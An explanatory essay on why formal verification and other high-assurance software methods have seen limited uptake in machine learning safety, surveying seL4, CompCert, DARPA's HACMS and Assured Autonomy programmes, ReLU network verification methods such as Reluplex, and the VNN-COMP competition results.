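# Why high-assurance software methods have seen limited uptake in machine learning safety

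## What high assurance means, and what its uptake in machine learning would look like

High-assurance software is built so that its critical properties are supported by proof or comparably strong evidence. Engineers mostly reserve it for systems where a failure could kill people or let an attacker take control of a machine, such as aircraft controls, medical devices, military vehicles and operating system kernels. Assurance means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence that justifies it. A pilot may rightly trust an autopilot but lack assurance in this sense, because the pilot cannot produce that evidence.

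Formal verification gives the strongest grounds for confidence in a system. It means proving mathematically that the system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A computer usually checks the proof. The best-known formally verified systems are seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. Both are large and intricate. A sorting routine is a simpler example because it also has a program, a specification and a proof, but fits on a page.

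### A sorting routine and its proof

Insertion sort is the method many people use on a hand of cards: take the items one at a time and slip each into its place among those already in order. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the routine in about a dozen lines of code. What must it do? "Put the list in order" sounds sufficient and isn't. A routine that threw away its input and returned an empty list would pass, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification therefore needs a second part, that the output contains the same items as the input. For every list *l*:

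sorted(sort(*l*)) and permutation(*l*, sort(*l*))

Here "sorted" means that no item is larger than any item after it, and "permutation" means that the second list is a rearrangement of the first.

The second part is easy to get slightly wrong. *Case Study*, from a tutorial for F*, a programming language designed with proofs in mind, starts from a deliberately weak version, which requires only that every value in the input appear in the output and vice versa. A routine could satisfy this version and still turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. The Princeton chapter guards against such mistakes by giving two definitions of "sorted" and proving that they are equivalent. That raises confidence, but the chapter warns that "you can't prove that you have the right specification", so somebody has to read the specification and judge whether it captures what people wanted.

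Suppose a programmer now runs the routine on a thousand lists and every output is right. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so a thousand tests cover less than 0.03% of the cases for lists of that length, and lists can have any length. The tests are still decent evidence for a routine this simple, since most mistakes would show up early. A proof, however, covers every possible list. Appel points out in *Verified Functional Algorithms* that testing can do this only when the number of possible inputs is finite. The proof for insertion sort uses induction. An empty list is already in order. If the routine works on every list of *n* items, it also works on *n* + 1 items, because it sets one aside, sorts the other *n*, and inserts the remaining item in its place, which keeps the list in order without losing or duplicating anything. The routine therefore works on lists of every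 length.

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program that checks each step of a proof that a person has written out in full. Appel argues that a machine must check proofs about software because they can be huge and someone must repair and recheck them each time the program changes. Mechanical checking also makes it unimportant who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that the checker is a small piece of code that will reject an invalid proof, even one from a language model that hallucinates.

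TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, illustrates the value of covering every case. It runs on billions of machines, according to de Gouw and de Boer. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to prove the Java version correct, which failed because the code had a bug. TimSort divides an array into stretches that are already in order, keeps a record of their lengths, and merges them. Its programmers had reserved a fixed amount of space for that record, assuming that each length in it is greater than the next two combined. If the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the routine merges 25 and 20 into 45 and then checks only the last three entries, which satisfy the assumption. It stops there, although 120 is now less than 80 plus 45. On a suitably arranged array of 67,108,864 items, violations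 like this one add up until the record outgrows its space and the program crashes. An ordinary set of tests would be very unlikely to include such an array. Java's maintainers had already received a bug report about this code and had listed the bug as fixed.

The team then repaired the routine and proved that it always finishes without crashing. They did not prove that the output is in order, or that it contains the same items as the input. A program can therefore have a machine-checked proof that does not cover what its users care about most, so anyone assessing a "verified" system needs to know which specification was proved.

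A proof also depends on what it assumes. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) recalls a binary search, a routine for finding an item in an ordered list, that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known book and then tested. The routine finds a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum. This works for mathematical integers, but a Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program crashes. This can happen only with arrays of about a billion items or more, which were unthinkable in the 1980s, so the flaw escaped notice for two decades. The same flaw was in Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, and also affects merge sort.

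Engineers use the term trusted computing base for the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for a guarantee to hold. For the proved insertion sort, it includes the core of the proof assistant, the compiler that turns the routine into machine code, the operating system and the processor. Its size matters because users have to trust all of it. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the Linux kernel at roughly 20 million lines of code and seL4 at about ten thousand. Proof can shrink the trusted computing base but not eliminate it. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the correctness proof no longer guarantees what the machine will do.

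### Programs and trained networks

Everything so far concerned code that a person wrote for a reason. A reader of the insertion routine can say what the line that compares two numbers is for. A neural network is a long calculation involving a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation, and a training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished network tells one bird from another, and no parameter comes with a statement of its purpose. Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what a part of a network responds to, but doing so is more like studying an organism than reading a design.

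Conventional assurance relies heavily on the design. Engineers refine requirements into a specification and the specification into code, and they can trace each line back to the requirement it implements. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, an overview from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe says machine learning is hard to assure this way because "the data is the algorithm". Goodloe notes that an engineer may have gigabytes of bird pictures and still have no specification of a hummingbird.

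The software that runs a neural network is an ordinary program, not an especially long one, and someone could prove that it does its arithmetic correctly. That proof would be useful, but it would not show whether the network's answers are any good, because those depend on the parameters. To prove something about the answers, a verifier has to work out what the given parameters imply. People can do this when they can state a property exactly. One such property is that the network's label for a given picture stays the same under any change to the picture smaller than a set amount, which can be stated without defining what the label refers to.

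### Proofs, arguments and processes

Proof is only part of what high-assurance engineers do, and perhaps the smaller part. Wayne remarks in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that most people who work on high-assurance software never use formal methods. The label "high-assurance methods" covers at least three things, and a field could adopt any one of them without the others.

Proofs about code vary in strength, and *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a range. At one end, the type systems built into programming languages run automatically on any amount of code but establish rather weak properties. At the other, proof assistants can establish that a program does everything its specification requires, but they need expert labour and, when the paper was written, could handle at most around 100,000 lines.

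A structured argument from evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting and backs each step with evidence. That evidence may be a proof, but it may equally be test results, operating history or expert judgement.

High assurance also involves disciplined engineering processes, which govern how people work. Civil aviation, which has an exemplary safety record, relies on them heavily. Goodloe describes how a project begins with requirements and hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, done before anyone decides how to prevent them. Engineers must then show at every later step how the design traces back to those requirements and hazards. For the most critical software, the industry's guidelines call for tests in which every decision in the code, and every condition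 within each decision, takes every possible outcome. Another such process is independent review by people who did not build the system. Processes can achieve a lot by themselves. Wayne cites Cleanroom, a method based on careful documentation and very thorough code review, without proofs or even unit tests. It brings defects below one per thousand lines of code when done properly.

In practice, engineers freely combine these methods. *Formal Methods Examples*, a page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes growing opportunities to link formal methods with safety cases and hazard analysis. The distinction still matters for machine learning because the obstacles differ. Without a specification, a team can't begin a proof, but it can still list the ways its product could hurt someone or ask outsiders to look for more.

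### What would count as uptake

Machine learning safety is work on preventing harm from learned systems. These include the networks that steer vehicles or read medical scans, and large language models, which are networks that learn from very large amounts of text, then produce text and act through it. People in this field want justified confidence that a system will not do certain things. High-assurance engineers have pursued the same kind of confidence for more than half a century, with some impressive results. Yet most work on machine learning safety, especially on large language models, has not used their methods. The question is why, and how far the answer differs between proofs, arguments and processes.

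"Limited uptake" is a vague charge until one says what uptake would consist of. Four things would count.

The most direct form of uptake is proof about the model itself, and such proofs exist. Researchers have run a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, an exactly stated property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports entries from eleven teams, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The field is active and growing, but the competition's organisers still call network verification "an open problem", and Ladner and colleagues write that deep-learning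 systems in use largely lack formal guarantees.

Proof about the software around a model would count too. Verified kernels already exist, and they can confine a program whether a person wrote it or a training procedure produced it. There are also tools for building monitors that check a system as it runs. Goodloe, who helped develop one of these tools at NASA, gives the example of an autopilot that uses machine learning and must keep the aircraft inside a fixed boundary. A monitor can check the aircraft's position against the boundary without any insight into the network, but it can't check in the same way whether a classifier correctly labeled an image as a Persian cat.

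Safety cases are an established practice in several older industries, and some developers of large language models have begun to publish them. The main doubt about the developers' safety cases is how much their evidence can support.

Certification means that an authority accepts a system for use after checking it against a published standard. In aviation, a joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE International has worked since 2019 on how to certify learned components. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish ED-324, their standard for equipment that uses machine learning, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still listed it as a draft in December 2026, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting material on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial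 and reward, has a target date of June 2027. ED-324 covers aeronautical equipment, so it does not apply to chatbots or coding agents.

People tend to explain the limited uptake in one of three ways. The technical explanation is that nobody can write an exact specification of the harms that matter, and that the models are too large for proof anyway. The economic explanation is that proof cost too much and no customer or regulator required it. The cultural explanation is that machine learning researchers accept measured performance as evidence, while high-assurance engineers want an argument that covers every case. All three could be true, but they imply different predictions. If the main obstacle was cost, uptake should rise as proofs become cheaper. If the main obstacle was specification, cheaper proofs should spread through the software around the models but rarely cover the models' own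 behaviour. If the main obstacle was culture, machine learning researchers should be passing up proofs even where the property is easy to state and the proof costs little.

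## What seL4, CompCert and DARPA's HACMS programme achieved

An operating-system kernel has full control of the hardware, so the rest of the machine has no protection from a bug in it. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of one kernel, seL4, does what its specification requires. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein says he believes this was the first complete proof of its kind for a general-purpose kernel. Earlier projects had mostly stopped at the specification, or had proved properties of a model of the code and relied on testing and inspection to check that the code matched the model.

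seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept in it only what needs full control of the hardware. Device drivers and other services run outside it as ordinary programs.

### The seL4 proof, level by level

*seL4*, the team's report on the proof, describes the kernel at three levels of detail. One part described this way is the scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next.

The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. At this level, the scheduler may pick any thread (a strand of a running program) that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. The executable model specifies how the scheduler chooses. Threads have priorities, threads of equal priority take turns, and the kernel keeps queues of ready threads so that it can find the next one quickly. The C code does the same job with arrays and pointers arranged for speed.

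The link between levels is called refinement. A detailed level refines a more abstract one if the abstract level allows everything the detailed level can do. Suppose threads A, B and C are ready and B has the highest priority. The abstract specification allows running any of the three or idling, so the model's choice, which is always B, is permitted. Refinement would fail if a stale queue could lead the model to pick a thread D that was still waiting for a message.

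To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R that holds between an abstract state σ and a detailed state *s* when they describe the same situation. They then showed, for every step the detailed kernel can take from *s* to *s*′:

if R(σ, *s*) and *s* → *s*′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, *s*′)

So if the two levels start in matching states, they still match after one step and, by the same kind of induction used for insertion sort, after any number of steps. The team proved that the model refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the model, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The theorem holds even when the programs running on the kernel are buggy or malicious, because the team assumed that a program may make any change to the memory it can access.

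In proving that the model refines the abstract specification, the team spent 80% of its effort on invariants, which are facts that must stay true throughout, and 20% on the correspondence between the two. For example, the priority queues repeat information in the threads' records, and the two must never disagree. Every function in the kernel has to preserve such facts, including functions that have nothing to do with scheduling.

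The finished theorem rules out whole classes of faults in the verified code, including buffer overflows, which attackers often exploit to run their own code. It doesn't by itself show that seL4 is secure, because security has to be defined separately. The team later defined and proved several security properties, including integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that these proofs were much easier because the team could work on the abstract specification and use refinement to transfer the results to the code.

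The work also uncovered many bugs. Proving that the model refines the specification led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the model. About half of these changes concerned mistakes in algorithms or design, such as a missing check on a program's input. The C code had another 160 bugs. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page from the research group behind seL4, testing and student projects had found 16 of them before the C proof began in earnest, and the proof effort found the other 144. Most were typing slips or misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The early testing was fairly casual, so these figures are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, but they give an idea of how many bugs careful programmers leave in under 10,000 lines of code.

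### Down to the binary, and what remains assumed

The 2009 theorem was about C code, but processors run machine instructions, so the team had to assume that gcc, a widely used compiler, translated the code correctly. Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed that assumption in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), without proving anything about gcc in general. They translated the kernel's C code, about 9,500 lines, and the 11,736 instructions gcc produced from it into a common form. Automatic solvers then showed, function by function, that the instructions do only what the C code allows. The complete result needed a lower optimisation setting than usual, which made calls to the kernel 15 to 20% slower. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* mentions a later version of the tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

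According to the seL4 Foundation, the proof also assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct. This code is mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for accessing the hardware directly. The hardware must work as the formal model describes, and the proof does not cover about 1,200 lines of boot code. Users must also trust that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak between programs leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

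The seL4 project reports no functional defect in verified code since 2009, over more than 15 years of tests and deployment. In the same period it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Configurations without a proof, such as the multiprocessor one, have also had defects. This is the project's own record, but its testers and users did find faults right next to the verified code, so it seems unlikely that they weren't looking.

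### Size and effort

In 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the boot code, and was 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proofs grew as the team added features and theorems. Klein and colleagues later counted more than 600,000 lines, some of them about components outside the kernel.

People quote the effort behind seL4 as either 20 or 25 person-years, and both figures are right. The team spent about 20 person-years on the proof, including 11 on reasoning about seL4 itself and 9 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing, specifying, prototyping and coding the kernel took another 2.5 person-years, for a total of 22.5. The 25 person-years cover the whole project and, according to Klein, include exploratory work and models that the team never used in the final proof, which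 probably explains the remaining difference.

Much of this effort was needed because the project was the first of its kind. The seL4 team estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, including the proof, or about twice what a standard cost model predicts for a conventional kernel with no assurance. seL4 also gives up little speed. Fisher and colleagues report that it passes a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel.

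### CompCert and the random programs

Sewell and colleagues checked the translation of a single program, whereas CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler translates. It states that the machine code refines the source program, meaning that the machine code behaves only in ways the source allows. Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA wrote the compiler and proved it correct in Coq.

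CompCert compiles a program in more than ten passes. Each pass converts one representation of the program into another and has its own proof. The code and proofs together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues offer two reasons why this was so much less than for seL4. The compiler's passes could be proved separately, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. Correct compilation can also be defined in a sentence, while nobody has a short definition of what a kernel should do. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with gcc at its standard optimisation setting.

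*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) came close to directly testing whether a theorem like this makes a difference that someone outside the project could detect. The researchers built a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. The hard part was generating programs that have a correct output. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large, and Csmith has to avoid them all because a program that does any of them may legitimately produce anything.

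"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 bugs found over three years in eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used. Each of the eleven, including CompCert, silently compiled at least one valid program into wrong machine code.

CompCert had six wrong-code bugs in its front end, the part that reads the source text, which had no proof at the time. One made the compiler treat a comparison between −1 and a number that is always 0 or 1 as false when it was true. Two more bugs came from a gap in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model did not require a certain number inside an instruction to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions that no PowerPC could run. The assembler, which runs next, caught them.

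Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the optimisations and most of the proof are, although the researchers spent about six years of processor time looking. They had found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence because they had designed Csmith to exercise that part of a compiler. Leroy responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of the front end, and by early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

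### HACMS: an experiment with attackers

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether components such as verified kernels and compilers could protect a whole vehicle. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, first had a red team of professional penetration testers attack the unmodified vehicles. In each of the three 18-month phases that followed, the researchers had to deliver working vehicles for the red team to attack again. The red team had six weeks per assessment and access to all the source code and design documents, but was not allowed to touch the vehicles. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and its guarantees did not cover radio jamming.

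The aircraft were an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter with room for two pilots. In the first assessment, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The team also compromised the Little Bird. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a paper by members of the seL4 project, reports that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

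The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. They wrote much of the code in Ivory, a restricted language that prevents memory misuse, and proved a few properties of the whole system, but they did not produce a correctness proof like seL4's for the code. The copter discards any message that is malformed or lacks proper authentication, and it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. These properties do not guarantee that it flies well. The red team spent six weeks on the new copter and failed to break in.

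That result is limited evidence for the value of proof. The original copter had almost no security, so ordinary authentication would probably have stopped the attack too. Fisher and colleagues also describe no conventionally rebuilt copter for comparison.

In the second phase, a harder test, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the machine into two partitions. One held the security-critical code. The other held Linux and an unverified program that processed camera images, since real vehicles contain a lot of software that is impractical to rewrite. The red team started with administrator's rights inside the Linux partition, as though it had already broken in. It wrecked the camera program while the copter was flying, but in six weeks it could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. The researchers modified the Little Bird in a similar way,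 with the same outcome, and its safety pilot noticed no change in handling. This phase is better evidence for the value of the seL4 proofs than the first, because the red team was attacking the property they cover, the separation of one program from another.

By the end of the programme, both aircraft also had a monitor that overrode the other software if the aircraft was about to leave a set area. In February 2017, the Little Bird flew a mission with a safety pilot aboard while hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

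Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in verification, did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into separate compartments and then rewrite the most critical ones. The camera and WiFi software stayed in Linux, with its bugs unfixed.

This approach works when keeping components apart is enough to secure the desired property. The argument from the theorems about the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. Isolation could stop a compromised camera program from seizing the controls, but it could not make the program's reports about the scene true, so the software that received those reports had to check them. The same would hold for a neural network in the camera program's compartment.

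### Bugs at the edges

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for ordinary bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores data across several computers and must keep it consistent when messages are lost or machines crash. Protocols for this are notoriously easy to get wrong.

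The researchers found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi's unverified code, for example, made only one call to the operating system to read a client's request, and the server crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those two steps lost data.

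Three bugs were in the verification tools. When the underlying prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool misread the output and reported that the program had passed verification, so it would have passed even a program that asserted something false. The IronFleet download happened to include incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

The other two bugs were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the part of IronFleet that ignores duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require that feature. IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they understood the relevant guarantee differently, and they added a comment to clarify their reading. A user who had assumed the other reading would have had a valid proof that did not establish the guarantee they expected.

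None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in everyday use, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total counts, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. But as with CompCert and seL4, the proofs held where they applied, and the bugs were at the boundary, in components of only a few hundred lines. Ordinary tests aimed at that boundary caught 13 of the 16.

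### What the successes had in common

The verified code was deliberately kept small. The seL4 team chose a microkernel because that design let them move everything else out of the part that needed proof. The HACMS engineers took the same approach with a helicopter, leaving most of its software unverified but isolated by seL4. Klein, writing about proofs constructed by hand, thought they might extend well beyond 10,000 lines for application code because its internal divisions are cleaner. He considered full correctness proofs infeasible for systems of millions of lines.

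The specifications also stayed fairly stable. CompCert could build on a published standard for C, and seL4 on the design of an established family of microkernels. This stability helped because some changes to seL4 required a lot of new proof work. Optimisations that did not change the kernel's visible behaviour took little effort to reverify, and a new system call that only combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But one new feature, which touched less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17% of the original effort.

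Finally, the same project produced the code and the proof, and let each influence the other. The seL4 programmers wrote their prototype in Haskell, a language that both they and the proof team could work with. They turned off interrupts for most of the time that the kernel runs, so the proof team did not have to reason about events in every possible order. They also gave up several convenient features of C that would have complicated the proof. The first lesson that Fisher and colleagues draw from eight verified systems is "Don't verify existing code". With existing code, the verifiers must first work out what it is supposed to do, and then cope with choices that its programmers made for other reasons, as the team that examined TimSort had to. People who verify a trained network are usually in a similar position, because the network is already finished and nobody shaped it with a proof in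 mind.

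## How neural networks are verified, and what the competitions show

A trained network is in one respect easier to verify than TimSort or seL4, because its structure is simpler. The most common kinds have no loops, pointers or interrupts. They multiply numbers by fixed weights, add them up and pass the results through a simple function, layer after layer. Unlike the seL4 team, people verifying a network don't have to work out invariants by hand. Given a network and a property to prove, a program can attempt the whole proof by itself.

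Formal methods researchers began trying to verify neural networks around 2010, when Pulina and Tacchella replaced the smooth curves inside a network with straight pieces and passed the result to a general-purpose solver. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that such tools could handle only very small networks, for example those with 10 to 20 hidden units, which are the intermediate results between a network's inputs and outputs. Networks in everyday use already had thousands or millions of hidden units.

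### A network small enough to verify by hand

Much of this research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, two ReLUs and one output, *y*:

*z*₁ = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂

*z*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁

*y* = ReLU(*z*₁) + ReLU(*z*₂)

Suppose an alarm sounds when *y* reaches 1.1, and an engineer wants proof that it stays silent whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At the center of that box, where both inputs are 0.5, *z*₁ is −0.5 and *z*₂ is 0, so *y* is 0. The engineer could test more points but not all of them, because the box contains infinitely many.

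The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The smallest value of *z*₁ is −2, when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, and the largest is 1, when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. Similarly, *z*₂ lies between −1 and 1. Each ReLU therefore produces a number between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since 2 is more than 1.1. It is loose because the calculation treats the two units separately. The two ReLUs can't both reach 1 at once, because the first does so only at *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, and the second only at *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1.

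A better method bounds each ReLU by a straight line instead of a single number, which preserves some of the connection between the units. For *z*₁ between −2 and 1, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two ends, so ReLU(*z*₁) ≤ (*z*₁ + 2)/3. For the other unit, ReLU(*z*₂) ≤ (*z*₂ + 1)/2. Adding the two and substituting the formulas for *z*₁ and *z*₂ gives:

*y* ≤ 7/6 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/6

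The inputs are never negative, so *y* is at most 7/6, or about 1.17. That is much closer, but still above 1.1.

Splitting the first ReLU into two cases proves that *y* never exceeds 1. If *z*₁ is zero or less, the first ReLU produces 0, and *y* is the output of the second, which is at most 1. If *z*₁ is zero or more, then *x*₁ is at least twice *x*₂, so *z*₂ cannot be positive. The second ReLU then produces 0, and *y* is the output of the first, which is also at most 1. Every input in the box falls under one of these cases, so the alarm never sounds.

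Researchers call the interval and straight-line methods bound propagation. Branch and bound combines them with splitting. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits a unit or a range of inputs in two and bounds each part separately. It continues until it has settled every part, found an input that violates the property, or run out of time. The leading tools differ mainly in how tight their straight-line bounds are, which unit they split next, and how many parts they can process at once on a graphics processor.

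### Why some proofs will always be slow

In the worst case, a verifier must split every ReLU into two cases, so a network with *n* ReLUs produces up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input violates a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no general method is likely to avoid this growth.

NP-completeness has two parts. Checking a proposed violation is easy, since anyone can run the network on that input. Finding one, however, is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It consists of a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. The proof turns such a list into a network. It writes true as 1, false as 0 and "not *c*" as 1 − *c*. For a clause whose three parts have the values *q*₁, *q*₂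 and *q*₃, one ReLU is enough to compute:

1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

A neural network can encode a 3-SAT problem. For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if any part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. It adds up these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is satisfied. Extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which nobody knows how to do.

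The theorem concerns the worst case and explains little about limited uptake. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition in neural network verification, includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools got all 100 right in 2026. Ordinary programs are even harder in the worst case, since no algorithm can decide for every program and specification whether the program meets the specification. People still verified seL4 and CompCert, because each project dealt with only one program and wrote it with a proof in mind.

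### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

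An earlier check of such a system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that covered every input in a region, for networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their method, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and lets them be inconsistent temporarily while it repairs mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. Often it doesn't need to split, because tighter bounds show that the ReLU's input cannot change sign. The researchers found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others.

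"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit per problem. Two of the five solved none, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

Reluplex was then tried on ten properties that mattered for the system. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours altogether. Another was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving this took nearly 110 hours for 41 networks, and the search timed out on the other four.

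In one network, Reluplex found an input for which the advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn for some time. In this case the specification was wrong, and trying to prove it revealed the mistake, as often happened with seL4.

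These networks remain a standard test. In 2026 the tools had to solve 186 problems based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each, and three tools solved them all. PyRAT, a French tool, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. Verification that once took hours on these networks now takes seconds, partly because hardware is faster.

None of the ten properties states that two aircraft will not collide. Whether they collide depends on how the aircraft responds to the advice, what the other aircraft does, and what the network advises a moment later. Katz and colleagues left connecting their theorems to actual collision avoidance for future work.

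### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

In 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme about this wider problem in vehicles and other machines with learning-enabled components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. DARPA wanted what it called continual assurance, in which engineers would gather evidence for safety during design and the machine would keep checking during operation that the assumptions behind this evidence still held. This differed from the usual practice of approving a design once, because a network may meet conditions that its training data did not include, and some machines continue to learn after delivery.

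Teams in the programme developed tools to verify networks and the control systems that contain them, monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and safety arguments that software can update during operation. Boeing contributed a test problem in which a network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Nobody can specify all the images the camera might record, so much of the safety argument for such a component has to depend on monitoring.

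The programme delivered methods, tools and demonstrations, and DARPA counts a neural network verification competition among its results. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge support from a later DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, so the field has had sustained public funding. The competition is the easiest of the earlier programme's results to assess because its organisers publish every score.

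### The competition's rules and results

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop, according to its website, and held its first contest in 2020. The seventh took place in Lisbon in July 2026, with 13 tools from 11 teams. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second in its first year. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

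The organisers group related problems into benchmarks, each with time limits that should total no more than six hours, and run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and loses nothing for running out of time. This scoring discourages guessing. In 2026 NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones on a benchmark of small text classifiers, which left it with a negative score.

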